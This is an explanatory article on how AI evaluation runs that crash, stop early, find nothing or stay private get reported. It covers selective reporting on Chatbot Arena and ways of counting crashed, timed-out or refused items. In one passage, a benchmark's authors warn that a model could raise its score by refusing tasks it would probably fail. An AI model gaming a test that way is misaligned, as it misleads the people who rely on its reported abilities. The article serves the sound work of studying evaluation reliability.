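# Reporting AI evaluation runs that failed, were abandoned or found nothing

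## Kinds of failed run, and why they go unreported

An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves. It consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. Companies cite evaluation results when they release a model, and governments, customers and other researchers rely on them. Many evaluations never produce a usable result because the software crashes, the money runs out, a check shows that the data are unsound, or the test finishes and finds nothing. Outsiders often hear only about the evaluations that worked.

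Suppose a team plans to test a new model on 500 programming tasks, but the company that serves the model has an outage after 310. The model has solved 217 of them. The release date is fixed, and the report is due before the team can restart the test. The team can publish 70 percent (217 of 310), publish 43 percent (217 of 500, with every missing task counted as a failure), or leave the evaluation out. In a milder case, infrastructure trouble meant that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, as Epoch AI points out in *Why benchmarking is hard*.

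### The basic terms

A run is one planned execution of an evaluation, with a fixed model, task set and procedure. Its capture is the stored record of requests, responses, errors and logs. A run can succeed while its capture fails, as happened with *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), which tested whether models withhold medical information that a patient needs. The main run produced 3,600 responses, and a detailed scoring procedure graded 245 of them. Gringras no longer has the individual records for those 245. The scores for harmful omissions survive, but the scores for harmful statements and the scorer's reasons do not. Gringras acknowledges that nobody can therefore recompute several of the paper's analyses from the released data.

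The primary measurement is the quantity a team names in advance as the answer to its study's main question. The denominator of a score is the number of items or runs the team computes it over, which is 310 or 500 in the example above.

Preregistration means writing down and dating the question, method and analysis before the data exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tried out its protocol on 14 existing models, registered it on 25 March 2026 with a rule for which future models would qualify, and then tested six models that came out later. The protocol could not have been fitted to the later models' answers, because none existed when it was registered.

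A validity gate is a threshold, also set in advance, that the data or the measuring instrument must pass before anyone interprets the results. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) uses a simple one. After every call, the software compares the model identifier that the provider returns with the one the researchers fixed beforehand, and it aborts on any mismatch. Without that check, some answers might come from a different model.

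A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string, so a reader can use a published hash to check that a copy of a plan is unaltered. The hash does not prove when the researchers wrote the plan, which would take an outside timestamp. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of four preregistered studies, publishes a hash of its plan but concedes that only the researchers' own private repository records when they froze it.

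### Five outcomes behind the word "failed"

A null result comes from a completed measurement that did not detect the effect it was testing for. How informative it is depends on what the measurement could have detected. Gringras preregistered the hypothesis that the gap between what a model tells a doctor and what it tells a layperson rises with the amount of safety training. Across five models the correlation was 0.10, and Gringras calls the test underpowered. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and chance alone would give a rank correlation of 0.9 or more in 5 of those, about 4 percent. Only a nearly perfect ordering would have passed the usual 5 percent threshold, so the result provides almost no evidence for or against the hypothesis.

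Other null results are themselves findings. Gringras cites a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues in which people who used a language model did no better than a control group, although the models alone identified the medical condition in 94.9 percent of cases. This is evidence against the models' usefulness to those people in that setting, but it does not show that the models lacked the medical knowledge.

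An incomplete run ends before all the planned data are collected. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes one by ARC Prize, a nonprofit that maintains the test. At the highest reasoning setting, o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles, 82 percent of them correctly. Earlier answers were more often right than later ones, and the puzzles it left unanswered tended to be ones that models with less computing power also failed. The 37 were therefore not a random sample, and 82 percent probably overstates the model's accuracy. ARC Prize published the figure with a warning and kept it off its leaderboard. The run still shows that o3 could solve about 30 of these puzzles at that setting, and that it often failed to return an answer.

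A void run finishes and its scores look normal, but a validity condition has failed. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard compares AI agents, which are models equipped with software (a "scaffold") that lets them use tools and act in several steps. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) recounts that in December 2025 the leaderboard's operators removed one scaffold for the customer-service benchmark TAU-bench after their logs revealed data leakage, meaning that material from the test had reached the agent. A score from a leaky set-up can't be used to judge whether an agent has the skill being tested. The same article mentions that an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in the benchmark's original form.

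An abandoned run is one that its operators stop and do not resume. Epoch AI did something close to this when it compared companies that serve open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens (word fragments) to take the science test GPQA-Diamond properly, so Epoch dropped several providers with lower limits from that comparison. Those exclusions are not evidence about the model's ability. Abandonment is much harder to interpret when the operators have already seen early answers. If a team finishes a run only when the first 50 tasks go well, its finished runs will make the model look better than it is.

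Finally, a run can be complete and sound, but its results withheld. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the exercise with the company Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. One participant confirmed in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), that the report never came out, and pointed to the date, January 2025, without naming a cause. The claim that political pressure was the cause still rests on press reporting. Companies hold back results too. Yang and Chen (2026) recall in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* that Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on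 a public comparison platform before one release. Withheld results may be excellent evidence for the people who hold them, but others can infer nothing from them and usually don't know they exist.

### Why such runs disappear

Many runs cost so little that repeating one is easier than explaining what went wrong. Hugging Face puts the cost of running one agent through the TAU-bench airline tasks at between $0.31 and $180, and a team that loses a run at the low end can start again the same afternoon. By contrast, a full pass through PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate published research, costs about $9,500. A team that runs out of money halfway through has a reason to present the partial result as if it were enough, or to report nothing.

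Outsiders see only one score. Yang and Chen note that neither the number of privately tested variants nor their similarity to each other is public, so they calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could survive instead of estimating how many there were. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) describes a similar problem in ordinary papers, with cases in which a reader cannot tell a single attempt from the best of a thousand. Reporting the cost would expose the difference, but cost was the item that the twelve papers disclosed worst.

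Crashes also look like technicalities. Epoch AI calls faults at the providers the biggest source of evaluation errors, and its own benchmarking site clears them before reporting a score, except in pathological cases. This is good practice if the faults occur at random, but often they do not. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that infrastructure configuration alone can move coding scores by several percentage points, sometimes by more than the gap between the top models.

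In IatroBench, for example, GPT-5.2 returned no text for 33.2 percent of the questions written in a doctor's voice and for none of those written in a layperson's. Of the 86 empty answers, 85 had hit the limit on output length. If the scorer treats an empty answer as a complete refusal, GPT-5.2 appears to withhold more from doctors than from laypeople. Without the empty answers, which the preregistration excluded, it appears to withhold more from laypeople.

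Null results are also hard to publish. *Position* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024), which calls for more negative results in machine learning, defines a negative result as a failure to show that a new method predicts significantly better than existing ones. It says that researchers who get one often drop the work because they expect journals and conferences to reject it. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* (2019) attributes this to a widespread belief that any positive result is worth more than any negative one. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) describes a typical consequence, in which several teams pursue the same promising idea, eight find no improvement and publish nothing, and two report that it works. Readers of the literature then see only the two successes.

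All this overlaps with cherry-picking, the choice of favourable evidence after seeing it. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, attribute it to the demand for large improvements, which gives authors a motive to pick datasets that suit their algorithm. *RSI-Master* (2026), a paper on automating the improvement of models, lists cherry-picking among other abuses, sorted by the stage of work at which they occur. The evaluation abuses include changing how the software judges answers and excluding failures from the denominator. The reporting abuses include publishing only the highest score, keeping only the lucky random seeds, deleting failed runs and passing off degraded runs as completed ones. Excluding failures from the denominator has much the same effect as cherry-picking among runs, but within a single score.

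These reporting abuses are usually called selective reporting, which means publishing some runs or outcomes and leaving out others because of what they showed. A team that discards a run after a power cut, without having looked at the answers, has not reported selectively, but readers must take the team's word that it hadn't looked.

### The dispute over disclosing every run

Those who want every started run recorded argue that nobody can judge how surprising a good score is without knowing how many attempts came before it. They also distrust the label "debugging", because whoever applies it has usually seen the output. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme, accordingly asks whether a team kept full logs, including failures and retries, detailed enough for a third party to reconstruct the run. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical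 and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of runs and give results from alternative testing conditions.

The opposing view is that most failed runs teach nothing. *Negative Results in Computer Vision* (2017) asks whether anyone should write a paper because a network did not converge after 10 passes through its training data, when 100 is usual. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies* argues that publishing all negative results would be impossible, uninteresting and a burden on the literature, and favors including them in large comparison studies instead. Even *The Case for Publishing Negative Evaluation Results* rejects a duty to publish "every disappointing run". It distinguishes negative results, which answer a question, from invalid ones, which belong in a review of methods. It also allows for delay or redaction where disclosure would expose an unfixed security hole,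 personal data or licensed material. For hazardous details, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave them out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement.

Most of these objections apply to publishing papers or details, and have little force against reporting a count of runs. One line saying that a team started four runs, two of which crashed and one of which failed its identifier check, would not overwhelm readers or help anyone build a weapon. Confidentiality may still be an obstacle if a contract prohibits disclosing that a test exists.

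The objection about debugging is more serious. Evaluation software rarely works the first time, and counting every false start would obscure the runs that matter. A team can settle this by deciding beforehand that trials on practice tasks are debugging and that every run on the real tasks after the plan is frozen counts, however it ends. Outsiders still cannot see a run that nobody logged, so the rule works only if teams choose to follow it.

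### What the claim needs

Even after fully disclosing a failure, a team can draw only conclusions that don't depend on the failed measurement. In the outage example, the team can say that the model solved 217 of the 310 tasks it attempted, but it would need the 190 missing answers to claim that the model solves 70 percent of all 500. It can say that the new model beats its predecessor on those 310 tasks only if it has the predecessor's answers to them.

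Repairing a benchmark can invalidate some claims based on a published table but not others. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark for AI agents, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. After they repaired the tasks, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but the order of the agents hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Any exact score quoted from the old version would have to be corrected, while a claim that one agent ranked far above another could probably stand.

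## Chatbot Arena: private variants and withdrawn scores

Selective reporting can distort a ranking even when every score in it was measured soundly. Chatbot Arena is a well-documented case. University researchers launched the website in May 2023, and companies, journalists and academics came to treat it as the standard ranking of chatbots. Its operators have been called LMSYS, LMArena and now Arena.

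A visitor to the site types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Ranking the models by their share of wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look too strong. Arena therefore fits a Bradley-Terry model, a method that statisticians also apply to sports and online games. It gives each chatbot i a strength βi and takes the probability that i beats j to be

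1 / (1 + e^(βj − βi)).

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The method can compare two chatbots that were never paired, as long as a chain of common opponents links them. To get a readable rating, Arena multiplies the strength by 173.7 (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10) and adds 1000. A model rated 100 points higher than another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them, and a model rated 10 points higher should win about 51.4 percent.

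The site also hosts models that companies have not released. Under the policy LMSYS (2024) published on 1 March 2024, such a model appeared without its real name and stayed until its rating stabilised or the provider withdrew it. LMSYS then gave the provider the rating in private, along with up to 20 percent of the votes, and took the model off the site. A test the provider withdraws early is an abandoned run, and a finished test whose rating stays private is a complete run with a withheld result.

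### Counting the unnamed models

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tried to measure how much of this private testing took place. They combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 public models from 42 providers. Several of them work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience there. In late 2024 they noticed that visitors were seeing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals. When they asked the operators about this, they learned that some providers were testing several variants in private.

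Arena appears to strip private tests from the data it publishes, so the researchers had to look for them on the live site. Between January and March 2025, a script entered 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and prompted both models for their identity. For example, 73 responses from a model the site called "kronus" identified it as Llama, from Meta. Arena discards votes from battles in which a model reveals its identity, and as a further precaution the script voted only for ties.

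In this way Singh and colleagues matched 64 private models to 10 providers and found 14 more whose provider they could not identify. On the main leaderboard, Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27 of them, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. None came from a university. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that interpret images.

A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence. Some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT, and two of Meta's 27 are on the list because of a single answer each. Llama 4 was also a family of models, so the 27 were not necessarily all candidates for the same place on the leaderboard. The count could also be too low, because the script could have missed variants it never encountered. Arena confirmed that it had helped Meta with tests before the release, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool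 for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Arena does not contest the number in its published reply to the study.

The abstract of the NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* omits Meta's name and adds that the provider with 27 private variants then released one model publicly, which ranked second. The scores of the withheld variants are still unknown, so nobody outside the two organisations can tell how much the choice contributed to that ranking.

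### How much luck can add

The contribution of luck can be calculated under simple assumptions. Suppose a provider tests N variants that are in truth equally good, with a true rating μ. Each observed rating is μ + sZ, where s is the standard deviation of the rating error and Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). If the errors are independent, the highest observed rating is μ plus s times the largest of N such draws. On average it therefore exceeds the truth by

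s × e(N),

where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. The chance that all N draws fall below x is Φ(x)^N, with Φ(x) the chance for a single draw, and e(N) follows from that distribution. It is 0 for one variant, about 1.5 for 10 and about 2.0 for 27. It grows slowly because each extra draw is less likely to beat the best one so far.

A realistic s depends on the number of votes. If a model wins about half of 3,000 votes, the standard error of its win rate is 0.5/√3000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near an even split, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so s is about 6.3. In general, s is 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which gives 11 points after 1,000 votes.

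| Variants tested | Expected maximum e(N) | Average overstatement after 3,000 votes each | Average overstatement after 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points | 25 points |

A model rated 13 points above another should win about 51.8 percent of the votes between them, an edge few users would notice. On a crowded leaderboard, 13 points can still move a model past several others.

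The two sides of the dispute nearly agree on this case of equal variants. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Their formula, s√(2 ln N), gives an upper bound on the average gain; the exact average here is 14.3 points. The operators' simulation, which started from real Arena data, produced about 11.

### Variants that really differ

Real variants are seldom equally good. Late in development, a company usually has several candidates, trained with different data or settings, and each does better on different tasks. If their true ratings have standard deviation t, the observed ratings have standard deviation √(t² + s²), and the highest exceeds the family average by e(N) × √(t² + s²). If t is 20 points and s is 6.3, the highest of 27 observed ratings is about 42 points above the family average.

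Most of that lead is real. If skills and errors are normally distributed with standard deviations t and s, a fraction t²/(t² + s²) of the winner's observed lead reflects true skill, and the rest is luck. In the example, the chosen model is on average 38 points better than the other variants, and its rating is only 4 points too high. Real differences between variants increase what a provider gains from testing many of them, but reduce the error in the published rating, because luck less often decides which variant wins.

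Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias and note that it would remain even with unlimited votes. Their simulation starts from a family of models with an average rating of 1200, generates votes and fits the Bradley-Terry model to those votes. With 20 variants, the best observed rating is about 50 points higher than with no private testing. In a second simulation, a provider whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by picking the best of several variants, while the rival submits only one.

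These results depend on how much the variants' ratings are assumed to vary. To gain 50 points from 20 variants, a provider needs ratings with a standard deviation of about 27 points. The summary at the start of the same part of the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, which would need a standard deviation of 65. The larger figure was probably left over from an earlier version of the simulation, since the operators objected to a 100-point claim and said they were working with the researchers on amendments. The companies have not published their variants' ratings, so the true standard deviation is unknown.

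### Two experiments on the live site

The researchers also tried the method themselves. In March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names, without telling Arena that they were the same. They used only two copies to limit the time they took from volunteer voters. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

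The confidence intervals for the identical copies were about 21 points wide on each side. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard error s was about 11 and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. The operators object that the two intervals overlap and that the result is no evidence of different rankings, since Arena accounts for this uncertainty when it assigns ranks. They are right that the voting system behaved as it should, but the experiment was meant to show that a provider can benefit from ordinary noise. A provider that published the better of two identical copies would overstate its model's score by about 6 points on average.

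The 38-point gap between the two larger models is about 2.2 times its standard error, so at least part of it probably reflects a real difference in how much voters like them. A provider that chose the higher-rated one would probably have picked the model Arena's visitors prefer, with a rating slightly inflated by luck. One pair of each kind is too little data to estimate how much a typical company gains.

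### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena defends private testing as a service to everyone. It argues that a good benchmark should help people find the best model, and that any non-trivial gain has to come from a better model. The Decoder quotes a shorter version, in which LMArena calls it "a positive thing" if testing helps models satisfy the preferences of millions of people. Arena also tells visitors that companies try out many variations behind closed doors anyway, and that the site lets the public take part.

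The technical part of the reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two effects that the researchers had combined. If one version of a model is better than another, choosing it is legitimate. If it only scored higher by chance, the error in its score shrinks as votes accumulate, and Arena keeps collecting votes on the published model from people who had no part in choosing it.

This argument is correct about what the rating measures. A company that publishes the best of 27 different variants has a good model by Arena's standard, and its rating will eventually be accurate. But the argument doesn't address the complaint that this is unfair to a company that submitted one variant because it didn't know it could submit 27. A reader who uses the leaderboard to compare the two companies would be comparing the best of 27 variants with the only one the other company submitted.

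The two sides also disagree about who knew the rules. LMArena points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. By its count, it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that Cohere had never tested privately before their study and that some of the nine models were part of that study. The 2024 policy did let providers withdraw a model, so calling the practice secret goes too far. But LMArena promised to state "explicitly" in future that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording was unclear on this point.

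Another dispute is mostly about definitions. LMArena objects that the study put the share of open models at 8.8 percent, when the official figure was 40.9 percent. The lower figure covers only models under fully open licences. In the current version of the paper, these models account for 8.9 percent of the data, and models with public weights but more restrictive licences account for another 29.7 percent. The total, 38.6 percent, is close to LMArena's figure.

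### How fast fresh votes remove the error

The claim about fresh votes can be tested with the same arithmetic. Suppose the chosen model collected 3,000 votes in private and m more after release, and Arena pools them all. The error from selection then falls to 3000/(3000 + m) of its initial value. For 27 equal variants, the error starts at 12.7 points and falls to 7.6 after 2,000 fresh votes, 3.2 after 9,000 (about the ordinary standard error of the rating at that stage), and 1.3 after 27,000.

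If Arena instead dropped the private votes and started again, the selection error would disappear at once. The rating would be less precise for a while, with a standard error of 7.8 points after 2,000 votes. The selection error therefore tends to zero, as the operators claim, but how soon depends on whether Arena keeps the private votes, and none of the published policies specifies which votes enter the calculation.

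The timing matters because readers look most closely at a model's rank when the company announces it. According to LMArena, the site used to list a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of the test. A score on the day of release could therefore be based entirely on votes whose results the provider had already seen. In that case, the score of the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would be overstated by 15 or 16 points on average.

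Fresh votes also correct only the rating of the model that receives them. Meta's April 2025 entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the Maverick model that the public could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to please human voters. They released more than 2,000 of its battles for inspection and added the downloadable version to the site. More votes would have made the experimental version's rating more precise, but it would still have been the wrong rating for anyone using the downloadable version.

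A provider can also learn from the prompts visitors send to its private variants. Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 percent by running three variants instead of one. In January 2025, 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word.

To test how much Arena data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small model on different mixtures. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users, the version with no Arena data won 23.5 percent of comparisons against a Llama model, and the version with 70 percent Arena data won 49.9 percent. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, the 70 percent version scored 65.9 percent, slightly below the 66.5 percent of the version without Arena data. LMArena objects that a language model, rather than human voters, judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain cannot be read as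 a gain on the leaderboard. The objection is fair as far as the size of the effect is concerned. But if such training makes a model better at typical Arena questions, new votes will also reflect the improvement, because new visitors ask similar questions.

### What Arena changed

In their reply, the operators promised to say openly that every provider may test several variants, to mark retired models, and to label a score "provisional" if the provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The label would stay until 2,000 votes had come in after the release. If the same pool also held 2,000 votes from before the release, half of the selection error, or about 8 points for the best of 27 equal variants, would remain when the label came off.

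The rules in force on 30 April 2026, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), differ from that plan. The label is now "preliminary" and applies to any model that gathered its votes anonymously, however many variants the provider tested, so it covers more models than the operators first proposed. Arena removes the label once the model has "enough" fresh votes but doesn't specify how many, so outsiders can no longer check when it should be removed. Arena lists a rating only once it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more, according to the policy.

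Several rules address the problem that Maverick exposed. A company can now show an unreleased model on the leaderboard only if it publicly commits to releasing it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version is identical to the one on the leaderboard. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days.

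Arena has different rules for public and unreleased models when a provider wants to stop a test. Once the test of a public model has begun, nobody can pause or end it, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete, so a company cannot withdraw a public model because its score looks disappointing. A provider can still withdraw an unreleased model at any time, and Arena still gives the results only to the provider. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated and apparently later version, keeps both rules and still allows providers to test several variants.

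The 2026 policy leaves out two measures that Singh and colleagues had proposed. Their first recommendation was that Arena publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. They also proposed a public limit on private tests, for example three variants at a time. With three equal variants and 3,000 votes each, the average overstatement would fall from 13 points to about 5, although a provider could still test three more afterwards.

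Arena did become more open about public models. The researchers had found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the official list of retired models included only 47. Arena now publicly lists all models it retires from battles, and LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records changes to the method. Neither covers the private variants that companies tested and withdrew.

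### What a list of withdrawn entries would repair

Arena is well placed to keep such a list because it runs the tests itself. It could record each variant when the test starts, as medical trial registers do, without relying on companies to report their own failures. So far it has published only a total. According to LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, the site had by then carried out more than 300 tests of unreleased models, alongside more than 400 public ones.

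Even just reporting the number of variants tested for each released model would help. If a provider tested 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the released model's first rating would be too high by at most about 13 points on average, under the assumptions used above. This is a maximum because luck matters less when the variants really differ. A reader who knew the number of variants and votes could ignore a 5-point lead and trust a 60-point one.

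With the scores as well, the reader could estimate how much of the lead was luck. If the 27 ratings had a standard deviation of 6 or 7 points, which is what chance alone would produce after 3,000 votes each, the whole 13 points should be deducted from the winner's score. If the standard deviation were 21 points, most of the differences would be real, and a deduction of about 4 points would be enough. The researchers' simulation depends on how much real variants differ, and the list would show that too.

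A list would not remove the real advantage of testing many variants, and it would miss any selection done outside the Arena. Singh and colleagues note that rankings on ArenaHard correlate at 98.6 percent with those on the Arena, so a company could compare 100 variants internally and submit only the best. This would not inflate the rating through luck in the Arena's votes, but it would still favour models that suit this kind of question.

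The main argument against publication is confidentiality, since companies may not want to reveal products they are still developing or have abandoned. Arena could address much of this concern by waiting until the provider releases a model from the same family, then publishing each variant's label, dates, votes and score without describing how it was built. Variants from projects that never led to a release would need a separate deadline. A strict rule might also lead some companies to test less on the site, so visitors would get less early access to new models.

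## Counting items that crashed, timed out or were refused

An evaluation score depends on how the team counts items that produced no result. Suppose a team asks a model 200 questions. The model answers 120 correctly and 60 wrongly, and the other 20 crash, time out or are refused. The score is 66.7 percent (120 of 180) if the team drops those 20 and 60 percent (120 of 200) if it counts them as wrong. If the model had answered all 20 correctly, it would have scored 70 percent (140 of 200).

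### How far missing items can move a score

Let n be the number of planned items, s the number answered correctly and m the number without a result. The score that the model would have reached on the full set lies between

s/n and (s + m)/n.

The distance between these bounds is m/n, the share of missing items, so adding questions does not narrow it if the same share goes missing. A benchmark of 20,000 questions with 2,000 missing has a tenth of the sampling error of the example above, but its bounds are still 10 points apart. The bounds therefore cannot replace a confidence interval, which measures the uncertainty from sampling these questions rather than others.

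Dropping the missing items always gives a figure within the bounds. It amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on the missing items as on the rest. If the model's accuracy is a on the items it answered and b on the missing ones, and f is the share missing, the full score is (1 − f)a + fb. Dropping the missing items overstates it by

f(a − b).

If the model in the example would have solved only a third of the 20, the overstatement is 0.1 × (66.7 − 33.3), or 3.3 points.

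A team may ignore missing items if the cause of the loss is unrelated to whether the model would have been right. A provider outage nearly meets this condition if the software asks the questions in random order. A time limit usually doesn't, because hard questions take longer. In an intermediate case, the loss depends on something the team has recorded, such as the type of question. Suppose 100 of the 200 questions were easy, and the model answered 90 of them correctly with none missing. Of the 100 hard ones, 20 went missing and the model solved 30 of the other 80. The totals are the same as before, but the team can now average the two groups by their planned sizes. This gives 63.75 percent (half of 90 percent plus half of 37.5 percent), almost three points below the score that leaves out the missing items. The correction works only if the missing hard questions resemble the hard questions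 that the model answered.

Missing items can also change which model scores higher. A second model that completes all 200 questions and solves 130 of them scores 65 percent. That is lower than the first model's score if the team drops the missing items, but higher if the team counts them as wrong. Because the first model's score could be anywhere from 60 to 70 percent, the team can't tell which model would score higher with no items missing.

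### Benchmarks that count a missing answer as wrong

Some benchmarks keep the denominator fixed even when some items produce no usable answer. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JMed48k*, tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japanese licensing examinations for 11 health professions. They count refusals, unreadable answers, server errors and missing records as incorrect. They say this makes the models comparable and stops a model from raising its accuracy by abstaining on difficult questions. They removed 93 questions for which the Japanese health ministry had no single usable answer, but did so for every model.

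The drawback is that a server error is not evidence about a model's medical knowledge. A model that can answer the questions correctly but runs on an unreliable service gets a lower score, and readers cannot tell why from the score alone.

The rule can also change the size of an effect. Xun and colleagues asked 2,579 questions with and without the accompanying images, and used the difference in accuracy to measure the images' contribution. Without the image, OpenAI's GPT-5 models sometimes returned an empty answer and explained that the figure was missing, which was sensible but counted as an error. A guess would sometimes have been right, so the rule makes the images look somewhat more useful than they would if every model had to guess. Xun and colleagues examined this in a separate test that required the models to guess, and did not change the main rule.

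*SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 146 problems in analysing data on gene activity across tissue. Each agent attempted each problem three times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a failure. Agents used up their limit of 100 steps in 119 attempts, all of which failed. These attempts all came from two versions of xAI's Grok, which averaged more than seven formatting errors per problem and often spent their remaining steps on retries.

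The strict rule is easy to defend here because the agents had their full allowance and wasted it, but it still lowers the score. The two Grok versions passed about 24 percent of their 876 combined attempts. Excluding the 119 attempts that hit the limit would raise that to about 27 percent, close to the 27.4 percent scored by GPT-5.1, a stronger model.

### Benchmarks that leave some items out

*BioSecBench-Surveillance* (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026) scores timeouts and refusals differently. Its 100 tasks ask agents to analyse genetic sequences from pathogens, for example to identify a virus in wastewater, and 16 combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task three times. The paper counts a timeout as wrong because experts with the right methods finish well within the six-hour limit, so an agent that runs out of time has probably chosen a poor approach. It excludes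 refusals from the denominator.

Refusal rates depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's models refused 27 to 29 percent of the tasks in the PI scaffold, but 8 to 9 percent of the same tasks in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex. Anthropic's models refused 18 to 31 percent, and xAI's refused none. Claude Opus 4.8 in PI and GPT-5.5 in Codex tied for the highest score, at 50.2 percent.

The tie depends on the rule for counting tasks without a score. Opus 4.8 has a score on only 83 of the 100 tasks. If the other 17 counted as failures, its score would be at most 42 percent, and GPT-5.5's would be about 46 percent. If Opus 4.8 had solved all 17, its score would be about 59 percent. Neither bound is a plausible estimate of its skill, but the range between them is too wide for the tie to establish much.

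Bhasin and colleagues warn that a model could improve its score under this rule by refusing tasks it would probably get wrong. A model that can solve 50 of 100 tasks would score 62.5 percent if it refused 20 of the other 50. They found no such pattern in the models they tested, and recommend pairing the benchmark with a separate test of refusals.

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a benchmark of Australian clinical rules, has far fewer missing results. Epstein asked 28 models 142 questions twice, first without help and then with the governing rule supplied. Of the 7,952 planned answers, 38 have no usable result. Epstein caused 28 of these by supplying an outdated guideline for one question. The others were six unreadable replies, three timeouts and one request that a provider rejected for exceeding a rate limit. Epstein excludes all 38 but also reports the scores with unreadable replies counted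 as wrong, which lowers Claude Fable 5 from 82.2 to 81.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 74.3 to 73.7 percent.

Epstein left out two other models entirely. One provider rejected all 284 calls to Gemma 4 31B, and Qwen 3.8 27B returned 67 empty replies out of 284. For Qwen, the lowest and highest possible scores over all the calls would be almost 24 points apart. Epstein argues that its remaining answers would be a biased subset. He names both models in the paper so readers know he tried them.

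AusClinBench also excludes any question that no model answers correctly in either condition, because Epstein treats it as unclear, so the denominator depends on which models took part. When he added 15 models in September 2026, some of them solved questions that the first ten had all missed, and those questions then counted against the first ten. This change, together with repairs to two questions on which he retested every model, moved the first ten models' scores by up to about 1.4 points. At least one model has now solved each question, so the rule no longer excludes any.

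### A ranking that turns upside down

Excluding refusals matters most in *Science Prediction Universe*. Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents descriptions of laboratory experiments and asked them to rank the experiments by their measured outcome, such as reaction yield. The score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 on average for a random one and −1 for a perfectly reversed one. Of 100 public tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused 69. The provider's safety filter for biological risk caused all of these refusals.

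The grading software gives −1 to any run without a valid file. Under this rule, the two models take the bottom two places among 13 configurations, with average scores of −0.329 and −0.537. When Tu and colleagues exclude refusals and other runs without a ranking, and add 16 private tasks, the same two models take the top two places, with 0.486 and 0.438.

A score of −1 is a harsh penalty, since an agent that shuffled the experiments at random would average 0, but the reversal doesn't depend on it. If each unscored public task counted as 0, Opus 5.5 would average about 0.22 and Fable 5.1 about 0.14, and they would still take the last two places, though Opus 5.5 only narrowly. The average for Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from −0.34, if every unscored task counted as −1, to 0.78, if every one counted as 1. That range is too wide to determine its rank.

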